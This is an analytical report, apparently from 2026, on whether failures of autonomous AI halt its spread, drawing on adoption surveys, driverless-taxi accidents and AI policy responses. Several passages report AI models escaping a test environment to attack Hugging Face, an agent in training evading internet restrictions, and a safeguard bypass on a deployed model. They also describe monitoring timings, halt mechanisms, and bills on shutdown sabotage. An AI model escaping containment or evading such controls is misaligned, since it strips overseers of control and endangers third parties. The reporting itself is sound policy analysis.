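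Despite rollbacks, 98% of these companies were increasing their investment in AI in 2026, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*. Of those that had rolled back an agent, 91% had considered or were considering a new communications provider. Sinch has a commercial interest in publicising that figure, but it is more consistent with companies trying to fix their AI systems than with giving up on AI.

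### Putting people back in charge

Many companies never gave their AI agents full control. In a 2026 survey of 951 companies by the consultancy Bain & Company, 38% said their agents needed human approval. Another 32% let agents work within limits and called in a person for exceptions, and only 7% used fully autonomous agents. These figures don't show how many companies had restored human approval after a failure, because a company that required it from the start would give the same answer. To measure that, researchers would have to survey the same companies again after a failure.

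Requiring human approval can remove much of the saving that justified using an agent. Suppose an employee takes ten minutes to handle an insurance claim and six minutes to check an agent's work on one. A fully autonomous agent saves all ten minutes per claim. The average saving is eight minutes if the employee handles one claim in five and leaves the rest to the agent, but four minutes if the employee checks every claim.

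Bain's results are consistent with this. Among companies that met their savings targets for automation, 50% let agents act without approval, at least in routine cases, compared with 38% of those that fell short. Causation could also run the other way, since companies with more reliable agents can safely give them more freedom. Bain found that 90% of companies were raising their automation budgets, even though the savings had often been disappointing.

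Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a well-known example of a firm returning to human staff. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive said that a focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting staff so that customers could always reach a person. Chappidi and Singh cite Klarna as an example of changing priorities. The assistant continued to handle most enquiries, so the discontinuance was only partial.

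It is hard to say how many companies have done the same. ITPro cites a 2025 Gartner analysis suggesting that companies were backtracking on AI customer service and rehiring workers. Large-scale rehiring seems unlikely so far, because few companies had cut jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found AI-related reductions in employment at only 2% of US firms.

### Has business use of AI fallen?

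National surveys show rapid growth in firms' use of AI, although each survey defines use differently. If failures were driving many firms away from AI altogether, the surveys should show slower growth or a fall.

| Survey | Who counts as a user | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, old question | Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | 4.6% (early 2024) | 10% (September 2025) |
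| US, new question | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 21.7% (July 2026) |
| Canada | Used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months | 6.1% (spring 2024) | 19.2% (spring 2026) |
| UK, firms with at least 10 employees | Uses at least one AI technology | About 12% (September 2023) | About 35% (June 2026) |

The first three American figures come from EIG, a think tank. The July figure comes from an analysis of Census Bureau data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026). The Canadian figures are from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), and the British ones are from the Office for National Statistics.

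The American rate's apparent jump from 10% to 17% in two months came from a change in the survey question. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements would have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. Allen found that the new question raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, from about 5% to about 12%, and by 10.6 points in professional services, to 33%.

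The mid-2025 dip among large firms, to about 12%, seems to have continued into the autumn. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in November that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop in adoption at firms with more than 250 employees. By spring 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau put use at 37% of firms with at least 250 employees, but it was using the new survey question. Use could have tripled since the summer, or the change in wording could explain much of the difference.

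Part of the dip may have been noise. Allen's figures imply that only about 440 of the roughly 20,000 firms answering each survey were that large. With a simple random sample of that size, a result of 12% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Averaging several surveys reduces the margin, but the fall was only about 2 points. *Are we in an AI bubble?* (Ramp, 2025) found the opposite pattern among customers of Ramp, a financial services company that tracks their spending. In September 2025, the share paying for AI rose among large businesses and fell among small and medium ones.

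Results from the new question can be compared with each other. They show that AI use rose from December 2025 to May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees and didn't change significantly among smaller ones. TechInformed (2026) reports that just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Widespread unexpected failures would probably have left use below expectations.

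These surveys are much less sensitive to partial discontinuance. A bank that withdraws a customer service agent but still uses AI to detect fraud still counts as a user. In Britain, only 10% of firms using AI said they used it extensively. Under the Canadian question, a firm that gave up AI ten months earlier also counts as a user, so even complete withdrawal shows up late.

### How many firms stop?

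The Census Bureau's survey could in principle measure how many firms stop using AI. It divides about 1.2 million firms into six panels and contacts each firm every 12 weeks for a year, so researchers could count the firms that report using AI in one round but not in a later one. The published results give only the share of firms using AI. Only about 10% of firms respond, and those that keep answering may differ from those that don't.

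Ramp's payment records come closer to measuring how many companies quit. In 2022, barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product were still subscribers at the end of the year, compared with more than 80% in 2024. The share that quit within a full year of subscribing may be higher than these figures imply, because a company that subscribed in November had little time to cancel. Ramp's customers may also be unusually keen on AI, since 43.8% of them were paying for it in September 2025. Still, the increase suggests that companies have become less likely to cancel AI products.

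JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) examined bank payments by 4.6 million small firms. By the end of 2025, 17.7% had paid for an AI service at some point, including any that have since stopped. The share of these users who paid consistently rather than sporadically rose from about 55% in 2023 to about 63% in 2025. Sporadic users haven't necessarily quit, so the rise is only indirect evidence that fewer firms are giving up AI.

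A company may also stop using one AI supplier but keep using AI. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reports that the share of businesses paying for AI stayed at 45% in November 2025, while the share paying OpenAI fell by a percentage point and the shares paying Anthropic and Google rose. According to AI Directory, Ramp's May 2026 index had 34.4% of businesses paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI. Some businesses pay both, so these figures don't show how many switched. Price or quality may also have mattered more than any failure.

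### What remains after a system is withdrawn

Withdrawing an AI system doesn't return an organisation to how it was before. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes effects that can remain, including lost skills, distorted records, altered routines and unpaid obligations.

Staffing is the most immediate problem. If an agent handles a share f of a company's enquiries and the company has cut its staff in proportion, withdrawing the agent multiplies each remaining employee's workload by

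1/(1 − f)

If staff take over from an agent that handled 20% of the work, their workload rises by a quarter, and if it handled two-thirds, their workload triples. In Sinch's survey, 35% of companies named extra work for human staff as the main consequence of an agent's failure. Hiring more people may not be enough if those who knew how to handle difficult cases have left, or if the remaining staff are out of practice. A company can therefore withdraw an agent fairly easily while it still has experienced staff, but may find it much harder a few years later.

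An AI system's mistakes can remain in a firm's records after the firm stops using the system. For example, a bank might withdraw a biased credit model but leave its "high risk" labels in customers' files. Employees would still see the labels, and a new model trained on those files could learn the same bias.

Such effects are difficult to document inside private companies. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that gave job applicants one to five stars and learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The company gave up the project because it couldn't reliably correct the bias. Recruiters had seen the tool's recommendations, but Frimpong accepts that any lasting influence on their judgement is an inference, since nobody has published an independent account of what happened afterwards.

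In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 that treated dual nationality as a risk factor when flagging possibly fraudulent claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth protection services removed children from affected families in more than 1,600 cases.

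The algorithm flagged claims, but officials demanded repayment, so switching off the algorithm could not cancel the debts or correct the officials' conduct. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. According to government reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

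## What happened to driverless taxis after serious accidents?

Driverless taxis are the closest case so far of autonomous operation failing in public. Each one makes thousands of decisions per trip with nobody at the wheel, although remote staff can advise it, and its mistakes happen on public roads, where people film them. Of the three American firms with the best-known failures, Uber and Cruise gave up developing the cars, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept growing.

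### Uber went back to testing, then sold the unit

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her almost six seconds before the crash. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber kept the car's built-in emergency braking switched off during automated driving, and the employee who was supposed to watch the road was looking at a phone.

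Uber suspended testing everywhere, and eight days after the accident Arizona's governor barred the company's self-driving cars from the state's roads. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investment firm SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. In December 2020, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a smaller company, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

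Uber stopped road testing for nine months after the accident, but the accident can't have been the main reason it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora almost three years later, after investors had put in so much money. By then the pandemic had reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides, and the company was getting rid of expensive projects. A day after the Aurora deal, it announced the sale of its air taxi project, which had not had an accident like Tempe's.

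Uber's test cars always had a person behind the wheel, so its exit was closer to cancellation than to discontinuance. Uber also still wanted to sell driverless rides. Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reports that on 2 December 2026 Uber began offering fully driverless rides from Hyundai-owned Motional. Another supplier, Zoox, had joined the app in November, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026).

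### Cruise withheld the worst part of its accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her 20 feet underneath it. She survived, and Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that she received a settlement of roughly $10 million.

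Cruise, which General Motors controlled, met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown them video only up to the car's first stop, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had connection problems, and that staff had not told the regulators about the dragging.

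The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the missing information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise returned to a few cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

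### Accident, concealment or cost?

Cruise had a fix for the software fault within about six weeks, so the fault doesn't explain why the company stayed away for so long. Concealment probably explains part of it. Cruise kept carrying passengers for three weeks after the accident and lost its permits only once officials had seen the rest of the video. But that footage also showed them the dragging, so it's impossible to know whether they would have suspended Cruise if it had disclosed everything from the start. Arizona had barred Uber without any dispute over concealment.

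The direct cost of concealment was small. Cruise paid about $2 million in penalties to state and federal authorities over its reports of the accident, and about $12 million in total with the settlement. General Motors had lost $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, or about $7 million a day, so the accident's direct costs equaled less than two days of those losses.

Those losses came before the accident, so high costs were already reducing profitability, or were at least a long-standing weakness. General Motors attributed its exit to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. An accident can matter even when that explanation is true. Suppose a company expects to spend $2 billion a year for five years to build a business worth $15 billion. Ignoring interest, it should continue, because the business is worth more than the $10 billion it would cost. If an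 accident adds two years, the cost rises to $14 billion, and the company should still continue. But if a rival's growth also reduces the value of the business to $12 billion, the company should stop, though continuing would have been worthwhile without the accident.

Firms without a comparable accident left too. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022, and Ford said that profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off. Motional almost closed in 2024 before returning in Las Vegas. Cost could therefore have ended Cruise even without the accident, but the accident and its handling left General Motors paying for a business with hardly any revenue while Waymo took the lead. Without them, Cruise would probably have lasted years longer, and it might not have failed at all.

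### Driverless rides kept increasing

Waymo's growth more than replaced the rides that Cruise stopped providing. In the table below, the figures for May 2023 and April 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the October 2024 figure from a Waymo announcement, and the latest from Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

| Date | Waymo rides per week | What was happening |
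|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | Cruise was still competing in San Francisco |
| October 2024 | 150,000 | General Motors left two months later |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | Waymo had no large American rival |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | California barred Waymo from freeways |

Cruise customers who switched to Waymo kept using driverless taxis, just from a different company. The table can't show how many customers switched, or whether Waymo would have grown faster without the bad publicity.

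Fear of self-driving cars increased after the Tempe accident. Surveys by AAA, an American motoring organisation, found that the share of US drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. It was still 61% in early 2025, yet Waymo was adding riders quickly. A taxi company needs only a minority of the public as customers, so it can grow while most people are afraid of its cars. But it also needs regulators' permission, which frightened voters can put at risk.

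### California stopped freeway rides, not street rides

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in late 2025 (*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*). It suspended these rides in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. In June, Waymo told federal regulators about more than a dozen such cases (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo updated the software, and at the end of July the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

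The repair didn't work well enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and a video of it spread widely.

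On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. As with the Comet airliner, the longer halt came after the cars returned to service with a fix that failed.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country, where the DMV has no authority. This was a partial discontinuance, and its effect on the business was limited. Aguilar Prieto reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, and its cars kept running on city streets in all of them. Waymo also continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

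Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent remedy for this problem and was keeping the cars off freeways. The second concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision and that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

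Federal regulators are also asking whether an earlier software update failed. Waymo issued the update in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the recorded violations came afterward. Two federal agencies are separately investigating a collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

Waymo continued to expand despite these events. Two weeks after the planned return to freeways, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle. In September, Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* reports that on 2 December,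 three weeks after the freeway bar, Waymo offered accounts to teenagers in six more cities.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that set new standards for remote staff and require driverless cars to leave areas that emergency services have closed off. The rules also allow driverless trucks for the first time.

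Failures can increase without the cars getting worse if the number of rides grows. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the service spreads, the cars keep encountering situations their software can't handle. Waymo's weekly rides have more than tripled since October 2024. Even if serious mistakes per ride had halved over that time, the weekly number of mistakes would still have risen by about two-thirds.

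### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

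The two percentages cover different kinds of crash, so they don't conflict. The independent result makes it hard to dismiss Waymo's as company publicity, although the institute also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Neither percentage is enough to establish how often the cars kill people. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 271 million miles would involve about three deaths, so a difference of one death could easily be chance.

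A good average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a driverless car is 82% safer than a person on 99% of its miles but five times as dangerous on the 1% near roadworks, and that human drivers are equally safe on both. Its overall risk, as a share of a human driver's, is

0.99 × 0.18 + 0.01 × 5 ≈ 0.23

The car would still be 77% safer overall, but road workers would have good reason to want it kept away, so Waymo's crash record does not conflict with the DMV's order.

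### What if Waymo caused a death?

Customers in San Francisco could use Waymo when Cruise stopped, but they would have fewer alternatives if Waymo stopped. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit in the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026. If its national total was about 500,000, California provided about 70% of its rides. Without them, Waymo would give about 143,000 rides a week, slightly fewer than in October 2024.

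If the software had clearly caused a death, regulators would have good reason to stop the whole fleet, because all the cars run closely related software and might well share the fault. A halt would also do little harm because passengers can take an ordinary taxi, whereas steamboats and Gulf oil were much harder to do without.

Waymo would still be in a better position to return than Uber or Cruise was. Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles when one killed Herzberg, so a single death made their fatality rate look far worse than that of human drivers. Waymo could point to a record almost a hundred times as long, if people trusted its data. It would lose that advantage if it concealed evidence. Alphabet, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, can also afford a long halt.

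But Alphabet might not want to pay for one indefinitely. Waymo also has a cost problem, because its cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. A second fatal accident after a supposed repair would be more dangerous for the company than the first, since its freeway and school bus fixes have already given regulators reason to doubt its repairs.

A death would therefore probably cause a much larger drop in driverless rides than Cruise's withdrawal did, though the drop would probably be temporary. It would be smaller if Waymo had stronger competitors. In Las Vegas, passengers can already choose among Waymo, Zoox, Tesla and Motional, so halting one company there would leave three others operating unless officials blamed driverless cars in general.

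## Would a visible failure of autonomous AI halt its spread?

A failure of autonomous AI could end one company's product, stop research across a country, or have an effect somewhere in between. The table distinguishes five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One product withdrawn | Use of one company's agent or model | Use of rival products |
| Human approval restored in one use | Autonomous operation in that use, such as prescribing medicine | AI that advises doctors, and autonomous operation elsewhere |
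| A developer's pause | One company's training or testing | Use of its released products, and its rivals' training |
| A national moratorium | Training, or one kind of use, by every company in a country | The same work abroad |
| An international ban | The same activities in every country that joins and complies | Secret work, and work in other countries |

Restoring human approval is partial discontinuance. A developer's pause is discontinuance only if the company also withdraws models that people are using. Otherwise, it is like a utility stopping work on a new reactor while its old ones keep running.

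### Why a disaster might lead to a halt

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic found that people want strict regulation of hazards they dread, such as those that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. An accident with an unfamiliar technology can also cause alarm out of proportion to its harm if people take it as a warning of worse to come. Slovic's example was Three Mile Island, which killed nobody.

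An AI system that escapes its developer's control could cause similar alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke out of their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay about a bill proposed that month, says far fewer people were sceptical of AI oversight than a week earlier. By September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) was reporting that senators of both parties were pressing for a vote on AI legislation. But fear may not be enough to stop a technology. Waymo grew quickly while most American drivers were afraid of self-driving cars.

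A government that wanted to stop the training of the most advanced AI models would have to deal with only a few companies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments could control AI by controlling the chips it runs on, because very few companies make the best chips and large data centres are hard to hide.

Supporters of a halt can also cite the cases of restraint that Maas and AI Impacts have collected. If temporary bans tend to last, as AI Impacts argues, a six-month moratorium passed after a disaster might continue long after the alarm had faded. However, most of those cases involve technologies that people did not yet depend on.

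### Why it might not

Competition is the most common argument against a halt. Amodei (2026) is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely, though he does want development to slow down. Anthropic would lose a great deal from a halt, and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI can turn out well.

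*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. If it stops for six weeks and nobody else does, it loses about half its lead over the American rival. If the US government stops every American company for a year while the Chinese company continues, the American companies keep their relative positions, but the leader ends up three months behind the Chinese company.

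Competition explains why a company won't stop alone for long, but it doesn't rule out a government stopping all of them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common rules because it thinks a company that holds back alone can lose ground. The argument against a national moratorium depends on whether China would stop too. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is far short of a ban, but it could help them agree on what went wrong.

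AI also has many uses, and a bank that uses it to detect fraud has little reason to stop because another company's coding agent deleted a database. If the bank loses confidence in its own model, it can usually switch to a rival's. The availability of rival models makes it easier to withdraw a single product, but it also makes the technology as a whole harder to stop.

People may also disagree about what caused the failure. When an agent makes a harmful payment, the developer may blame the customer's instructions, the customer may blame the model, and both may blame the employee who was supposed to check the payment. A company that has cut its experienced staff may keep using an agent it no longer trusts because nobody else can do the work.

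### Is AI like nuclear power?

Nuclear power is the obvious precedent for a halt because people dread it and a few large organisations run it. But the effects of reactor accidents varied widely with the circumstances, as the table shows.

| | US reactors in 1979 | Japanese reactors in 2011 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand before the failure | Orders had fallen by about 90% | Reactors supplied about 30% of electricity | Business use and budgets were rising |
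| What stopped | New operating licences, for ten months | Every reactor, within about a year | Some training, for days or weeks |
| Main substitute | Coal plants | Imported gas | Another model, older software or human staff |

American nuclear power is a poor guide to what an accident would do to AI now. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, whereas most companies are spending more on AI. After an accident of the same severity, customers and investors would be much more resistant to giving up AI. That could change if AI disappointed them and companies cut their budgets. A disaster might then end projects that were already failing, and people might later blame it for the whole decline.

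Japan is a better precedent for a halt. After the Fukushima accident, it shut down all its reactors even though they were still useful, and it could replace their electricity, though at great expense. An AI disaster might likewise lead officials to halt valuable autonomous AI systems if they had the power to do so and people could tolerate the substitute for a while. Japan has since restarted 15 reactors, which suggests that such a halt may not be permanent.

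The analogy with nuclear power works better for training AI than for using it. Training the most capable models takes large, expensive and visible sites, as generating nuclear power does. But once a model exists, anyone who has the file can quickly copy it and run it elsewhere, even abroad, which nobody can do with a reactor.

AI also differs from nuclear power in that every copy of a model has the same faults, whereas reactors vary. Models that rival companies have trained in similar ways may share those faults too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models accessed real organisations' systems during tests. This makes it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's mistake.

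### OpenAI paused twice

OpenAI's responses in 2026 show what a developer may do after a failure that kills nobody. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company slowed model development in August because of the Hugging Face attack and, separately, early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have dangerous hacking skills. For two weeks, it stopped some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI also paused its largest training run.

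The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. It adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If OpenAI uses the same number of chips, a training run that would have taken 100 days will take about 120. That 20-day delay is longer than the two-week pause, and it applies to every such run.

These precautions didn't prevent another failure. In September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The Comet airliner's problem had also returned after a repair, but the second halt kept the Comet out of airline service for four years, whereas OpenAI's lasted 11 days.

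OpenAI has since made it easier to stop its own models. Under the rules it announced in August, monitoring tools must raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must then pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore misbehave for an hour after detection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system helps only if monitoring catches the problem in time. The company also no longer gives its most advanced models live internet access during training.

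During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. If a law required this, training would stay stopped until the developer had made its case, and regulators would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. The 1973 ban on supersonic flight over the United States similarly put the burden of proof on supporters of the technology. OpenAI accepts that its safety documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

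### Anthropic delayed training without an accident

In August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web. In November it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and protect it better from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

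A developer can therefore pause without having an accident of its own. Accidents elsewhere may still have influenced Anthropic, because its training delay followed OpenAI's two pauses and a public argument about the pace of AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei had called for a slowdown in September. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have delayed training without these events.

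The delay will probably have little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives, because it pauses only one stage of Anthropic's work. The company's smaller-scale research continues, as does its rivals' training. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of future AI progress.

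### Who was to blame for the Minab strike?

The deadliest failure linked to AI in 2026 had a much less clear cause. A strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February, killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. American forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, in the war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

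Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

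It isn't clear what the military changed afterwards. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and armed forces can change their targeting procedures without announcing it. Without those findings, outsiders can't tell whether the decisive mistake came from a database, a model, an analyst or a commander.

If a person approved the strike, it wasn't autonomous as this report uses the term, and a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it. The time available for each decision also matters. Checking 1,000 targets in a day at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours of work, or about 10 people working all 24 hours. At two minutes each, it takes about 33 hours, so two people could do it, but they would be unlikely to notice that a building had become a school. A rule could require enough time and independent evidence for each decision, as well as a person's approval.

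The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, but OpenAI quickly identified its own models as the cause and stopped some of its work. The Minab strike killed about 120 children, and nine months later people still disputed AI's role. These are only two cases, and wartime secrecy makes them hard to compare, but they suggest that a failure's effect on AI's spread depends heavily on whether people can agree that AI caused it.

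### Could the US government shut down a model?

The US government has already forced deployed AI models out of service once, though indirectly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and the models returned.

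Export controls are a clumsy way to stop a dangerous model, because they apply to foreigners, while the danger may come from anyone. Officials' authority was also unclear. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) asked which agencies decide whether a model can stay in use and how a company can contest the decision.

Four bills would create clearer powers to stop a model.

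| Bill | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a developer to slow or shut down a model in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Block a model's release or issue an emergency order to halt |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce Department regulator | Refuse the approval that a model would need before release |
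| FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce Department regulator | Block a dangerous model |

Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after news of the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Developers would also have to report incidents including unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage, and a model's sabotage of a lawful order to shut down (Tom's Hardware, *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*).

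A company that ignored a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A developer with sales of $18 billion a year takes in about $49 million a day, so the penalty alone might not be enough to make it obey. But defying the order would also bring lawsuits and bad publicity, which could cost far more.

The other three bills would regulate models before release as well as in an emergency. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The emergency power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately, but most other measures, including most of the testing rules, would take effect 18 months after the bill became law.

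The FRONTIER Act relies more on outside auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which has since been revised. Under that version, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk had to refer it within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. That might be too slow if a model were already attacking other computers.

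None of these bills was law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Legislators can respond to alarm with proposals within days, but passing a law takes much longer.

Most of the people pushing for these powers don't want to end AI. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents as a reason for mandatory standards and independent audits. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said AI would keep advancing "and it should". In Congress, at least, the incidents of 2026 have so far led mainly to proposals for regulation and temporary shutdowns, not for giving up the technology.

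### Which failures would lead to which outcome?

The outcome of a failure depends on how many other systems people think have the same fault, and on how well people can manage without those systems. The first and third rows below resemble past events, while the others are predictions.

| Failure | Likeliest outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
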